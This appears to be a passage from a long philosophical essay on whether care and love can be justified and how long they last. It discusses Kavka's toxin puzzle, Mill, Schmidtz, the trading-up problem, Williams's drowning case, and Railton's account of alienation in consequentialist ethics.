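In the terms used earlier, the demon's threat is a state-given reason to admire him, because it concerns the benefits of being in a certain state of mind, while courage would be an object-given reason. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that it is also a fact about the demon that he punishes people who don't admire him, so the threat seems to count as object-given after all. They consider drawing the distinction by what a person admires someone *for*. Someone who admires a lifeboatman for his courage has that courage in mind. People frightened by the demon want to find something to admire him for, and the threat doesn't help them find it.

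This second test suits care better. It is a fact about the sick man that he rewards people who look after him, but if the neighbour cares about him *as someone who will leave him a house*, the neighbour's concern is about the house. The sick man's loneliness is different, because someone moved by it already wants something for him.

### A million dollars for an intention

Suppose the sick man leaves his house to whoever truly cares about him, and his solicitor can always tell who does. The neighbour then has a very good reason to want to care, so one might expect him to start at once.

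A puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983 shows why he can't. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which will be paid or withheld before the afternoon, and she is free to change her mind. She may not use outside means to make herself intend to drink it, such as betting that she will or having someone hypnotise her.

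Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but intending to drink it for that reward is harder. She knows that tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to, so she cannot simply decide tonight that she will. She can say the words or imagine raising the vial, but neither is an intention. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and that a reward for intending to act is not such a reason. Gauthier disagreed, arguing that she can rationally form the intention and then drink, because she will still do better than if she had never formed it. Even if he is right, she can get the money only if she is ready to drink the toxin.

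The neighbour has the same difficulty with the will. He can decide to visit more often, but he can't decide to mind whether the man is lonely. He is better off than the woman with the vial in one respect, though. She will find nothing to recommend drinking the toxin, however long she looks at it, while he is visiting a man who really is ill and lonely, and who may also be good company. The will can give him a reason to keep visiting and paying attention, and he may come to care as a result. Kavka's rules forbid the woman from using indirect methods like this, but they don't apply to the neighbour.

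### How the Epicureans explained friendship

The followers of Epicurus held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, yet they also prized friendship. In Cicero's *De Finibus* (45 BC), their spokesman Torquatus reports three ways they reconciled the two.

Some Epicureans said that a friend's pleasure is not in itself as desirable to us as our own. But they also said that life without friends is dangerous and unpleasant, and that nobody can keep a friendship without loving the friend as much as himself. They concluded that a wise man will feel towards his friend just as he feels towards himself. Others, whom Torquatus calls more timid, said that people first seek each other out for pleasure, but as they grow close they come to love each other for their own sake, even if no advantage follows. They pointed out that people grow fond of temples, cities, dogs and horses simply through familiarity.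 A third group said that wise men make a kind of pact to love their friends no less than themselves.

Cicero answers them in the second book. When the Epicurean says that it benefits him to love his friend, Cicero replies that perhaps it benefits him to *seem* to. One cannot have the attitude without actually loving, and love does not come from working out the benefits. This is close to the point about the demon. Cicero also says of the pact that if wise men can agree to love their friends for nothing, they may as well agree to love justice for nothing too. The joke is fair because a pact runs into Kavka's problem, since the wise men can promise to treat each other well but cannot promise to feel anything.

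He hardly argues with the people who appealed to familiarity, saying only that they concede his point when they admit that people can act well without expecting pleasure from it. This is an objection to calling them Epicureans, but it doesn't challenge their account of how affection grows. That account fits the neighbour who came for a house and stayed because of affection, and one can accept it without believing that pleasure is the only good.

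### Mill on money and Schmidtz on having more to live for

John Stuart Mill describes a similar change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). People first want money for what it buys, but many come to want it more than anything it could buy. Mill says money has then changed from a means to happiness into part of what they think happiness is. He thinks the same happens with virtue. A child behaves well to get pleasure and avoid pain, comes to associate good conduct with pleasure, and eventually wants virtue for its own sake.

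An analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism helps explain "part of happiness." Cereal is part of breakfast, whereas a spoon is needed to eat it. If caring about a friend is part of a virtuous person's happiness in the way that cereal is part of breakfast, she is not using the friend to get something further. An egoist might insist that she really wants the satisfaction of seeing her friend do well, just as a hungry person wants the feeling of having eaten. The entry answers with the example of a parent who wants his young children to prosper long after his death. He will not be there to enjoy it, so his own satisfaction can't be what he wants.

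Mill's example of the miser raises another worry, which is that association can attach people to the wrong thing. After three years, the neighbour may have grown fond of the armchair, the tea and being a man who visits the sick, and only slightly fond of the sick man. He would be sorry if the visits stopped, but that wouldn't show which of these he missed. His reaction would reveal more if the niece moved in and looked after her uncle better than he had. If he wanted the sick man to do well, he would be pleased, even if he also felt a little hurt.

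Most of these changes are unplanned, but David Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, argues that people also have selfish reasons to bring them about. A person who cares only about himself has little to live for, and if he reflects on this, even his interest in his own survival may weaken. Caring about others gives him more to live for, but only if he comes to care about them independently of what he gets out of it. If he valued their welfare only as a means to his own, he would still lack the new ends he needs.

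So the selfish plan succeeds only by producing concern that isn't selfish. Schmidtz compares it to trying to acquire a taste for vegetables for the sake of one's health. The reason a person acts on when he helps is what matters, not his reason for wanting to become someone who acts on it. Schmidtz doesn't claim that people can produce concern at will. They control their actions and not their characters, but actions become habits, which shape character over time.

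Schmidtz admits that this argument won't convince everyone. Someone struggling to survive may be unable to take on new concerns. Others find something to live for in vandalism or war, or in ambitions that concern only themselves. Schmidtz imagines Thrasymachus, the cynic in Plato's *Republic*, laughing at the argument, and says that a reason can be real without being a reason for everyone. Hume made much the same concession to the knave. Schmidtz also thinks that people have a limited capacity for genuine concern, and that trying to care about everybody would make their lives worse. His argument supports caring about family, friends, neighbours and the strangers one meets, and respecting everyone else.

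### When the advantage ends

Cicero warned the Epicureans, as he also warned in *De Amicitia*, that a friendship formed for advantage will end when the advantage does. But the friendship can outlast the advantage if the advantage only started it.

Suppose two men each begin visiting a sick neighbour in the hope of inheriting his house, and each grows fond of the neighbour he visits. After a year in which neither has thought about the will, both learn that they will no longer inherit. The first man is annoyed but visits on Thursday as usual. The second never decides to stop visiting, but he is busy that Thursday and the next. The first man's care had become independent of the house. For the second, the house had become a background condition, meaning that he no longer visited in order to get it but would not visit without the prospect of inheriting it.

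Until the wills changed, the two men may have behaved in exactly the same way and felt the same too. If asked, both would have said truthfully that they came because they liked the old man.

The second neighbour's concern may have been real on the Thursdays when he came, but the sick man would have been unwise to rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person who follows the rule of never doing anything unless it is best for himself. He can still be moved by other people's good each time he helps them, so long as helping also suits him. The Encyclopedia calls his acts altruistic in a weak sense, but is reluctant to call him an altruistic person. That seems about right for the second neighbour too.

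Almost everyone has a limit to what they will sacrifice for others, so having a limit can't be what is wrong with the second neighbour. The first would presumably stop visiting if it were going to bankrupt him. But he stops only when caring requires too great a sacrifice, whereas the second stops as soon as it no longer brings him a profit.

Schmidtz's kind of advantage is harder to lose than a house because it comes from caring itself, but it can still be lost. He considers a soldier whose concern for his comrades has given him more to live for, and who now has to decide whether to throw himself on a grenade. Someone without those concerns may sensibly decide never to acquire them, but Schmidtz thinks that someone who really has them would be irrational not to act on them. This is compatible with Parfit's conclusion about Gauthier, even though the soldier acquired the disposition for his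 own good and it is about to kill him, because Parfit judges the act by the soldier's interests and Schmidtz by what the soldier now cares about most. If his comrades matter more to him than his life, he is unlike the farmer who wishes she could lose her honesty overnight.

Schmidtz does not promise that the soldier will go through with it. A person whose concerns are shallow may find in an emergency that he can drop them. None of these philosophers tested how many people are like the first neighbour and how many like the second.

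### Learning how the care began

Suppose instead that the will never changes, but the first neighbour's wife reminds him that he started visiting because he hoped to inherit the house. He had forgotten, and he is embarrassed.

It is not clear that this gives him any reason to stop. He visits now because the man is lonely and tells good stories, and both things are still true after his wife has spoken, however he came to notice them. Someone who learned to like vegetables for her health doesn't stop enjoying them when she remembers why she started. The people Schmidtz describes know from the start why they are cultivating concern for others, so if knowing were enough to destroy that concern, his plan could never work.

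The reminder does more damage if the neighbour's care rests on a belief. He may be devoted to the sick man because he thinks him unusually honest, and he may have talked himself into thinking so because it made the visits easier. A belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is true, so he ought to reconsider whether the man is honest. If the man isn't, the neighbour has lost one of his reasons for caring. It would be worse to discover that he visits *now* because of the house. He would then have been wrong about his present motives, and he may care about the man much less than he supposed.

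Mill thought that understanding the source of his concern for mankind had destroyed it. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he describes how his teachers used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the good of mankind. In 1826, at the age of twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He came to believe that the habit of analysis wears away feelings that rest only on association, because it shows that nothing in the thing itself connects it with the pleasure. In *Utilitarianism*, he says that moral feelings would also dissolve under analysis if they had no basis in a natural desire for unity with other people.

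If Mill is right, learning where care came from most threatens care that only rewards have ever supported. A neighbour who has discovered that he likes the sick man has less to fear than one who has only got used to feeling pleased on Thursdays. But Mill's own example of the miser is evidence against this, because a miser knows that money was once only a means and still hoards it. Mill's crisis is also weak evidence about attachments that come from training in particular. He says that he had stopped taking pleasure in almost anything, whether or not his teachers had encouraged it, which sounds more like depression than the effect of an argument.

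Mill began to recover when he read the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel. Marmontel describes losing his father as a boy and resolving to take his father's place for the rest of the family. Mill burst into tears at this passage, though he had nothing to gain from the Marmontels.

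## Caring because of what the other person is like

The neighbour who has forgotten about the house keeps visiting because the sick man is lonely and tells good stories. He wants nothing from the man except his company, but his care still has reasons, and those reasons could also apply to someone else, such as an old man across the road who is just as lonely and tells better stories.

Gregory Vlastos complained that Plato's lovers love the beauty and goodness they find in people but never love any particular person. If that were true of everyone who loves people for their qualities, such care would not be final, because it would be for the sake of wit or beauty. But a lover's reasons need not be his aim, as Taylor's definition of love allows. In *The Coherence of Love*, Soble compares this with admiration, since we can admire people for their fine qualities without wanting anything from them.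 The neighbour enjoys the sick man's stories, but he also wants the man's hip to stop hurting, so he cares about the man and not only about his sense of humour.

It is harder to say whether anyone can rely on such care, because the qualities may turn up in somebody else, or disappear.

### When someone better comes along

Lau (2021), in *Possessing Love's Reasons*, sets out the first difficulty with a dating app. Amal has been on several dates with George, and things are getting serious. An upgrade to the app, which profiles people with questionnaires and body scans, then matches her with Nayla, who seems to surpass George in intelligence, open-heartedness and moral virtue, the qualities that interest Amal. Few people think that she now has to leave George. Yet there are three plausible claims that together imply she should:

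- A person's good qualities are weighty reasons to love them.
- Knowing a fact that is a reason is enough to have that reason.
- Nobody should choose one attitude over another if she has weightier reason for the other.

Amal knows that Nayla has better qualities than George, so she ought to love Nayla instead, unless something else counts in George's favour. Anyone who thinks she may stay with George has to say what else counts in his favour or give up one of the three claims. Philosophers call this the trading-up problem. It makes George's position insecure even if Nayla never appears, because Amal would leave him in some of the circumstances that Pettit thinks a lover must allow for.

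Loving one person doesn't always mean giving up another. The neighbour could visit one old man on Tuesdays and the other on Thursdays, and parents don't abandon their first child when they have a second. But Lewis observes in *The aesthetics of coming to know someone* that even if nobody had to leave anybody, it would be absurd to have more reason to love an impressive stranger than to love a good friend.

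### When the qualities fade

The constancy problem can arise even without a rival for the lover's affection. Lord (2026), in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, describes a couple, Italo and Ifrah, who were devoted to each other when young. Ifrah has changed little with age, but Italo has become secretive, irritable and reckless, partly from boredom and partly from declining capacities. Lord thinks Ifrah might be allowed to love him less. But if the charms that justified her love are gone, it seems to follow that she ought not to love him at all, a conclusion Lord calls monstrous.

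Love for a person's qualities may outlast those qualities, because the lover may find other things to love. Amélie Rorty imagined a man, Louis, who loves Ella for her crisp playing of Scarlatti. Loving her changes him, and he comes to love her moods too, and the way she sits with her head bent when she listens to music. He can then go on loving her if she injures her hands, and he would not leave her for a better pianist.

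In *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, Wong (2025) replies that it would be a happy coincidence if Louis's tastes changed to match Ella. He might equally stop caring for Scarlatti, and his love would lose its grounds even though she played as well as ever. Somebody else's moods might also appeal to him more. Wong probably underrates how much people who live together shape each other's tastes, but is right that nothing guarantees a match.

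### Knowing about a quality and having it as a reason

Lau's own solution is that someone can know a fact without having it as a reason. In an example borrowed from Lord, Lois has ordered fish, and the waiter warns her that it contains salmonella. A renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless, so she eats the fish. She knows that it contains salmonella, which is a decisive reason not to eat it. But Lau argues that she doesn't have that reason, because she doesn't know how to use the fact as one.

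Appreciating a person's good qualities often takes first-hand experience. Reading on an app that Nayla is witty is like hearing that a painting is beautiful. Amal would have to spend time with Nayla to appreciate her wit and to find out whether she is still witty on a bad day. Amal may have little reason to do so, and if she marries George she will have good reason not to. Lau thinks that marriage vows work partly by giving people reasons to keep attending to each other, so that they go on finding things to love.

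This protects George mainly by keeping Amal away from Nayla. If the two women share an office for a year, Amal may acquire every reason that she could not get from the app. Lau accepts that love is less stable in such conditions and that people sometimes ought to trade up. Lau's possible example is a student from a small town who has a bland girlfriend and meets someone better at university. Lau also allows that a shared history, children or a promise can count in favour of staying. These may well keep Amal with George, but they are not qualities of his.

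Lewis thinks the trading-up problem rests on describing people too coarsely. Someone who loves an album for its vivacity, soulfulness and musicianship may learn from a reliable critic that another album has more of all three. This gives her a reason to listen to the other album, but no reason to value her own any less, because repeated listening has taught her subtleties that those three words don't capture. Lewis thinks the qualities that justify love are also so detailed that only someone in a relationship with a person can know them. On this view, Amal can't have more reason to love a stranger than to love a friend who deserves it.

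That deals with strangers, but not with a colleague whom Amal has come to know as well as she knows George. Soble also doubts that people are so distinctive, since we all draw "on the same stock supply of merits and defects". And some unique traits, such as our fingerprints, give nobody a reason to love us. Soble may underestimate how distinctive people are, because two people can both be kind in ways that their friends would never confuse. But even the most detailed description of George would fit an exact duplicate of him, and most people would not expect Amal to accept the duplicate in his place. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* notes that another copy often makes up fully for a lost book, whereas a bereaved lover cannot just get "another one". Amal seems to care about George himself, or about her past with him, and not only about what he is like.

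### The relationship as the reason

Niko Kolodny's 2003 view explains why it matters that the duplicate has never met Amal. "My reason for loving Jane, I suggest, is my relationship to her," he writes, in a passage that Wong quotes. Jane might be his daughter, friend or partner. Between friends or lovers, the relationship has to be a continuing pattern of concern for each other. Nayla may be more impressive than George, but she has no such history with Amal. If Italo and Ifrah still care about each other, his bad temper does not remove her reason for loving him.

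According to *On “Love as Valuing a Relationship”* (2007), a blog post about Kolodny's paper, Kolodny defines love as "a final valuation of a relationship" together with a non-final valuation of the person. This need not mean that lovers look after each other only for the relationship's sake. A father may get up in the night because the feverish child is his son, and still be worried about the fever rather than their relationship. The relationship explains why this child matters so much to him, but his aim is for the child to get better.

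Kolodny also thinks there can be good reason to stop loving someone. He describes a reputable historian who starts denying the Holocaust. The historian and his wife still care deeply for each other, but she can no longer respect him or see him as an equal. Kolodny thinks she would be justified in no longer loving him.

Kolodny has more trouble explaining how love starts. If only a relationship of mutual love could justify love, the first person to love would always do so without justification. He replies that friendly dealings can gradually give rise to concern when the other person seems likely to return it. Wong objects that salespeople have friendly dealings with their customers, and that many people would return one's concern, which brings back the problem of replacement. Carolyn Price adds that a man whose love is unrequited surely has better grounds for it if the woman is kind and charming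 than if she is mean and tiresome, though he has no relationship with her either way.

Wong tries to do better with the temporal relationship theory, which holds that love between two people has good grounds if they interpret their past, understand their present and expect their future in similar ways. These views have to concern aims that help make them who they are, such as raising a family. This explains how love can start between people who have no past together. Mary expects to be a parent, so she has more reason to love John, who expects the same, than Mark, who doesn't. John's kindness to small children counts in his favour because it indicates that he wants to be a parent.

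A couple's shared past can help them settle disagreements about the future. If Mary wants three children and John wants one, they may remember how much they enjoy their time alone together and agree on one.

Some of the theory's other results are hard to accept. Wong says that if the army promotes John and sends him abroad, and he now expects only one child while Mary expects more, she may have a reason to stop loving him. That seems more like a reason to argue, or at worst to separate, than to stop loving him. But if John falls into a permanent vegetative state and expects nothing at all, Wong thinks that a rich enough past can still justify her love. It is unclear why their past can justify her love when he can't plan a future, but might not when he wants a smaller family. Wong also admits that the theory's complexity may make it almost impossible to say whether someone's love is justified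 at a given moment.

### A value that everyone has

Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, looks for a reason for love that doesn't depend on how one person compares with another. He uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between price and dignity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we can exchange things that have a price for others of equal worth without loss, but people have dignity, so it is meaningless to compare their worth. Respect for someone's dignity stops us from using them for our own ends. Love, according to Velleman, is a stronger response to the same value, and it lowers our emotional defences. On this view, Amal cannot trade up, because Nayla has no more dignity than George. Italo also has as much dignity as he ever did.

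But everyone has dignity, and Amal doesn't love everyone. Velleman's explanation is that the way George expresses his dignity happens to suit her sensibilities. This may be why she loves him, but it doesn't give her a reason to love him in particular. Lord thinks Ifrah would be understandably annoyed to learn that Italo's only justification for loving her applied equally to her romantic rival.

Velleman also separates love from care. He thinks it is possible to love a troublemaking relative without wanting to be with him or to do him any good. The Encyclopedia replies that the wish to help may still be there but be outweighed by the wish to avoid him. If Velleman is right, love can survive a great deal, but the sick man could have a relative who loves him in this way and still have nobody to help with chores such as putting out the bins.

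Lord tries to combine Velleman's view with the thought that we love people for what they are like. He compares dignity to the colour red. Everything red is a particular shade of red, and each person has dignity in a particular way. Ifrah's way includes her sharp wit and her love of whisky and Rilke, and these particulars are reasons to love her. Old Italo still has dignity, though in a different way than when he was young, so Ifrah may go on loving him.

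But that only makes her love permissible. She may find the new shade hard to love, and Lord's theory can't predict whether she will manage it. Kolodny's and Wong's theories have the same limit. They explain when someone has good reasons to go on loving, but not how often people respond to those reasons.

### Love without reasons, and the regress

Harry Frankfurt thought love doesn't need a justification of this kind. In his view, children are valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and the love doesn't come from noticing how valuable the children are. This love then gives the parents reasons to do things for their children. Wong quotes his remark that "what we love and what we fail to love is not up to us", so there is no choice to justify. If love for someone had never rested on a reason, neither Nayla nor old age would be a reason to stop loving them.

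Love is involuntary, but it can still be open to criticism. Fear isn't up to us either, yet we can call a fear of needles irrational. Lord argues that if love can never be justified, nobody is worthy of love, however good they are. (He notes that Frankfurt may not have gone as far as this.) Love without reasons also isn't obviously more lasting. As Soble says, "love can be only as constant as its basis". If its basis is the lover's will or temperament, it will last only as long as those do, and the beloved can do nothing to keep it, whereas someone loved for her conversation can at least keep that up.

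The best argument for Frankfurt's side is a regress argument. Suppose that all care needs a reason, and that a fact can be a reason for someone only if he already cares about something it bears on. The neighbour cares about the sick man because the man is funny. That can then be a reason only if the neighbour already cares about being amused, and he must have a reason for that too, perhaps that laughing takes his mind off his work. The chain must end in something he cares about for no further reason, or he could never begin to care about anything.

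This is enough to answer the egoist, who thinks we can care for another person only because of some further interest of our own. His reasons for caring about himself must also end somewhere. If he can want his own life to go well without a further reason, he has to explain why nobody can want the same for someone else.

But having "no further reason" is compatible with having a reason. When the neighbour sees the sick man struggling with his coat, that struggle can be his reason for helping. He doesn't have to care about something else first. Lord compares love to sight. He believes that his kitchen table is black because he has seen it, and he doesn't need another belief to justify looking. A defender of Frankfurt might reply that a callous man would see the same struggle and feel nothing, so the reason must come from the neighbour's own concern. The two men must differ in some way, but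 what makes a person sensitive to a reason need not itself be the reason, just as good eyesight lets us see that the table is black without being evidence of its colour.

The regress therefore shows that some care doesn't depend on any further care. It leaves open whether such care is a response to anything.

### Care that nothing could end

If care had no reason, no discovery about the other person could count against it. Some people want a love like that, which doesn't depend on anything. *Should We Want to Be Loved Unconditionally and Forever?* (2023) is sceptical, and quotes Percy Bysshe Shelley, who thought that promising to love the same woman for ever was as absurd as promising always to believe the same creed. The article also compares lovers with readers. Some readers finish every book they start, so their finishing one tells us little about whether it was good. Others get through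 the dull patches but give up if the book stops being worth reading. A long relationship with someone like the second kind of reader is more of a compliment.

Part of the complaint against unconditional love is that it is arbitrary. George would not be flattered to learn that Amal would love him just as much if he were cruel and stupid. Soble adds that someone who loves regardless of merit could as easily have loved anyone else.

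Love that persists whatever the other person becomes can also be dangerous. Robert Nozick held that lovers form a "we" that becomes part of who each of them is, so that leaving would destroy part of oneself. Neera Badhwar objected that on this view a person could never stop loving, whatever the other became, and that this would be addiction, not love. Lau accepts that a woman whose husband has become violent may be unable to stop loving him at will, but says that his behaviour can give her decisive reason to separate from him, after which her love may fade. She may also fail to see how bad things are, and Lau thinks her friends and family then have a responsibility to help her see it. The habits that protect George from Nayla, such as interpreting a partner charitably and not looking elsewhere, could keep this woman with her husband for years. Lau answers that people can also have reasons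 to direct their attention elsewhere.

Love can be unconditional in a milder sense. Christopher Cordner suggests that "unconditional" often describes how someone loves now, rather than a promise about what they will do whatever happens. A man who attends to his wife only when it is convenient, or because he expects something in return, loves her conditionally in this sense.

### Ceasing to love and ceasing to wish someone well

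People who worry about love ending may have in mind the loss of the love itself or the loss of all concern for the other person. The historian's wife may no longer love him, but she can still hope that he recovers if he falls ill and, for his sake, that he comes to his senses. A woman who has left a violent husband may refuse ever to see him again and yet be glad to hear that he has stopped drinking. If she is glad for him, and not just because she feels safer, she still has some final care for him, even though she no longer wants to share her life with him and her mood no longer depends on his.

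Love and goodwill need different reasons. People love each other for their wit or kindness, or because of what they have been through together, and some of these reasons can disappear. The fact that someone's life can go well or badly is reason enough to wish him well, and it remains true for as long as he lives. Dignity, or something else that everyone has, is therefore a more convincing reason for goodwill than for romantic love. Goodwill can still end, since people do come to hate those they once loved. But they can't say that the reason for goodwill has gone, as they might if they had loved someone for his charm and he had lost it.

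The visitor who loved the sick man for his jokes lost her affection for him when he became bitter. If she still minded whether he was in pain, she still cared about him, though less. If she didn't mind at all, we might wonder whether she had ever cared about him or only enjoyed his company, though she may have cared once and then stopped. Even if she still wished him well, that might not have been enough to keep her visiting every week.

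## Caring because morality requires it

A visitor who no longer enjoys a sick man's company may keep coming because she thinks she ought to, and he might well be grateful. But most people would be hurt to learn that their husband or wife stayed with them for that reason, and the British philosopher Bernard Williams thought their hurt would be reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he tried in much of his work to see how people can theorize about morality without becoming estranged from what they care about most.

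### The man who saves his wife

Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two drowning people, his wife or a stranger. The case comes from Charles Fried, who argued in 1970 that nobody may prefer one person's interests to another's merely because of who that person is. Fried admitted that it would be absurd to make the man toss a coin, so he had to explain why the man may save his wife. According to *Tough Love* (Callcut, 2005), Fried suggested that when no impartial reason favours either person, saving his wife is no less fair than a lottery, because the stranger's husband could just as easily have been the one on deck.

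Williams replied that it should be enough that the woman is the man's wife. If the man also thinks that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, he has "one thought too many", and she might have hoped that he would not have it.

The extra thought hurts because it suggests that he wanted permission before saving her, and that without permission he would at least have considered leaving her to drown. It hurts even if it takes him only half a second and he still reaches her.

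Smyth (2018) argues in *Integration and Authority* that Williams made two mistakes in presenting the case. He put too much weight on what the man thinks as he dives in, although almost any moral theory can advise people to act in emergencies without stopping to think. He also wrote as though nobody should try to justify the rescue. In Smyth's view, the real difficulty comes later, when the wife is safe at home and the man wonders why he was right to save her. A moral theory has to give him an answer (the justification problem), and that answer has to fit the way he sees his own life (the integration problem).

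Tennis coaching passes this second test. A good player goes to the net at the right moment without thinking about it. If she asks herself afterwards why, the answer is that it helps her win, which is what she was trying to do.

Smyth doubts that followers of Immanuel Kant can give the husband an answer like that. Robert Louden, for example, argues that people have an indirect duty to form loving relationships, because a person whose private life is empty will fail morally too often. On this view, love is worth having because it helps people fulfill their other duties, such as not lying or stealing. But the husband pulled his wife out of the sea because he wanted her to live. He has to see his love one way when he acts on it and another way when he thinks about why it is good, and Smyth says that Kantians cannot tell him which view should take priority.

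This makes the extra thought more serious than a brief lapse during the rescue, and it also shows that the problem depends on which justification the man accepts. Smyth thinks the problem is much smaller for W. D. Ross, because Ross held that people are directly aware of several distinct duties. If what a man owes his wife is among them, he need not think of his marriage as training for honesty.

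J. David Velleman agreed that the man should save his wife, but wrote that the reasons have "nothing essentially to do with love". In his view, the reasons are the couple's commitments to each other, their dependence on each other, and the man's horror of losing her. Callcut finds this unbelievable, since the man's most obvious reason to save her is that he loves her. Callcut is surely right about a happy marriage. But if the man had fallen out of love with his wife years ago, he would still have a strong reason to save her before a stranger, and the commitments Velleman describes explain why.

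### John and Anne, Juan and Linda

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes one husband who has the extra thought all the time and another who has it only when somebody asks. The first, John, looks after his wife Anne with great sensitivity. When a friend admires this, John says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that nobody knows Anne's needs better than he does. He adds that his affection for her is such that it is no great burden.

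Railton thinks Anne might be hurt by this. She may have hoped that "It's Anne" would be reason enough, whereas John treats her needs, and even his own affection, as facts that make him the right person to help her. The same problem arises when people think about duties instead of good results, as in Railton's example of Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through months of depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for her, and that Lisa would do the same in return. Helen is sincere, but Lisa may find the answer chilling.

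The second husband, Juan, explains himself differently. "I love Linda. I even like her," he says, and after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost a part of him. When his friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have a relationship like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who needed help most. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. He also accepts that he can't always put his family first.

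Juan has thought about whether his marriage is morally defensible, but he does things for Linda for her own sake. Railton says that Juan's motives meet a "counterfactual condition", meaning that Juan would seek a different sort of life if he did not think his own was morally defensible. This condition is in the background of his care for Linda.

People who accept the constitutive claim will say that Juan's love is then not really for Linda. Railton replies that "strength is not the same as structure". To care about someone as an end is to have reasons that come directly from that person rather than through some other concern. Those reasons need not outweigh everything else. If they had to, nobody could care in this way about both a spouse and a child, because the two sometimes need different things and only one can come first.

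Railton also describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game itself, and he comes to love playing. He would have dropped the plan if his results had got worse, but he is not pretending to love the game. This resembles David Schmidtz's argument that selfish people have a reason to become less selfish, except that Juan's background reason is moral.

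Railton thinks some conditions are harmful. If the slightest change could end a relationship, he would call it infatuation rather than affection. He thinks it probably also matters what a commitment depends on. Juan's commitment depends on his moral character, and people often love each other partly for their moral character.

Railton's last example shows how much protection this gives Linda. She and Juan work in different cities and meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton asks us to suppose that Juan knows this would have done more good. As a consequentialist, Railton concludes that Juan acted wrongly, but he thinks Juan may still have the character he ought to have. If Juan were able to ignore Linda that week, he would be less devoted to her, and he might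 become cynical and do less good over his life.

The condition therefore applies to Juan's way of life and not to each thing he does for Linda, so he visits her even when the well would have been better. Railton also admits that a person can only try to meet such a condition. If Juan decided that his marriage was indefensible, he might still love Linda too much to change. That would be a moral failure, though it might comfort her.

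### Whether the condition is what alienates

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton misplaces the problem. They say relationships differ both in what people aim at and in the conditions that govern them. If so, it doesn't help that Juan never thinks about the condition that governs his relationship.

The case of the neighbour shows why this is a good objection. He had grown fond of the sick man and was not thinking about the house either, but he would not have kept visiting without the prospect of getting it. If that condition makes his friendship doubtful, it is fair to ask why Juan's condition doesn't make his concern doubtful.

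The worry is worse for consequentialists in rich countries, because there is always someone needier than their friends. In *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, Woodcock (2010) notes that a condition applied to each friendship separately would seem to end most of them at once. In *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, Elinor Mason (1998) answers that the condition should apply to the general disposition to have friends. Like Hurley, she thinks that being ready to drop friends for a greater good would rule out real friendship, so a consequentialist should give up the disposition only in very unusual circumstances. Mason's example is Sam, who catches a disease that makes him a violent, pathological liar.

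That also protects friendships that ought to end. Robert Card pointed out that someone may have a friend who is drawing her into crime and drugs, and whom she cannot help. She ought to end that friendship without giving up friendship altogether. Woodcock adds the case of a friend in financial trouble who wants help embezzling money from innocent investors. He concludes that people have to review their friendships often enough to end the indefensible ones, but not so often that they can no longer commit themselves to anyone. He doubts that there is a simple rule for this.

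The joke works because most people do not think a true friend would. As with Ruth and the getaway car, a person can refuse and still care. A woman who refuses to help with the embezzlement may lend her friend her own savings instead, and visit him in prison if he goes ahead without her.

Callcut's variation on the drowning case illustrates this. The husband is now the captain of the ship, and can save either his wife or a group of passengers. It seems to be his duty to save the passengers. Callcut says it is neither realistic nor attractive to think that love extends only as far as morality permits. That is plausible, but if the captain steers towards the passengers, his duty has limited what he does for his wife without reducing his love for her, as his grief afterwards would show.

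Some moral conditions do end a friendship completely. Cathy Mason (2022), in *What's Bad about Friendship with Bad People?*, argues that friendship with a seriously bad person is dangerous because friends take each other seriously and are open to each other's beliefs. But she notes that other loving relationships with bad people look acceptable or even good. If a mother visits her son in prison every month for thirty years after he has murdered someone, few people would think her less decent than the friends who stopped coming. So not all decent people have a moral condition that would end their care for someone, though many friends probably do.

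The usual condition also differs from Juan's. The embezzler loses his friend because of what he has done, whereas Linda could lose Juan without doing anything, if it turned out that people in happy marriages do less good than he supposes. Woodcock describes Ralph Nader, an American campaigner with few close relationships who had worked for the public for more than fifty years without burning out. In 1977 Nader publicly attacked Joan Claybrook, a former member of his group, because she had supported giving carmakers more time to install air bags. He later said that personal loyalty is an indulgence when people are dying on the roads. Woodcock thinks Nader may be an exception. But if Juan discovered that he was an exception too, and would work better alone, he would lose much of his answer to his friend.

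Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, describe what is missing in terms of the source of loyalty. They consider a woman who helps whoever she is most confident of benefiting. She will often help her friends, because she knows them well, but she will put a stranger first whenever her evidence about the stranger is even slightly better. They think a friend could reasonably hope for more, including a loyalty that would hold in other circumstances because it rests on concern for the friend. Juan is not like this woman from day to day, but his final defence of his marriage is that relationships like it make the world better, which is also true of other people's marriages.

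Cocking and Oakley therefore have a good case against a condition that requires comparing a friend with everything else one could be doing, but that case does not extend to moral conditions in general. Railton also points out that people who refuse to ask such questions may cut themselves off from everyone outside their own circle, and may even care badly for those inside it. For example, a husband can be grossly overprotective out of love, and a friend can encourage another's ruinous habits.

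### Kant's grieving philanthropist

Railton also gives duty a more helpful role. He thinks that when people are exasperated with a friend, or their love is under strain, the right thing is to do what they would have done out of love. He adds that people who have been close often develop a sense of obligation to each other that can outlast their affection.

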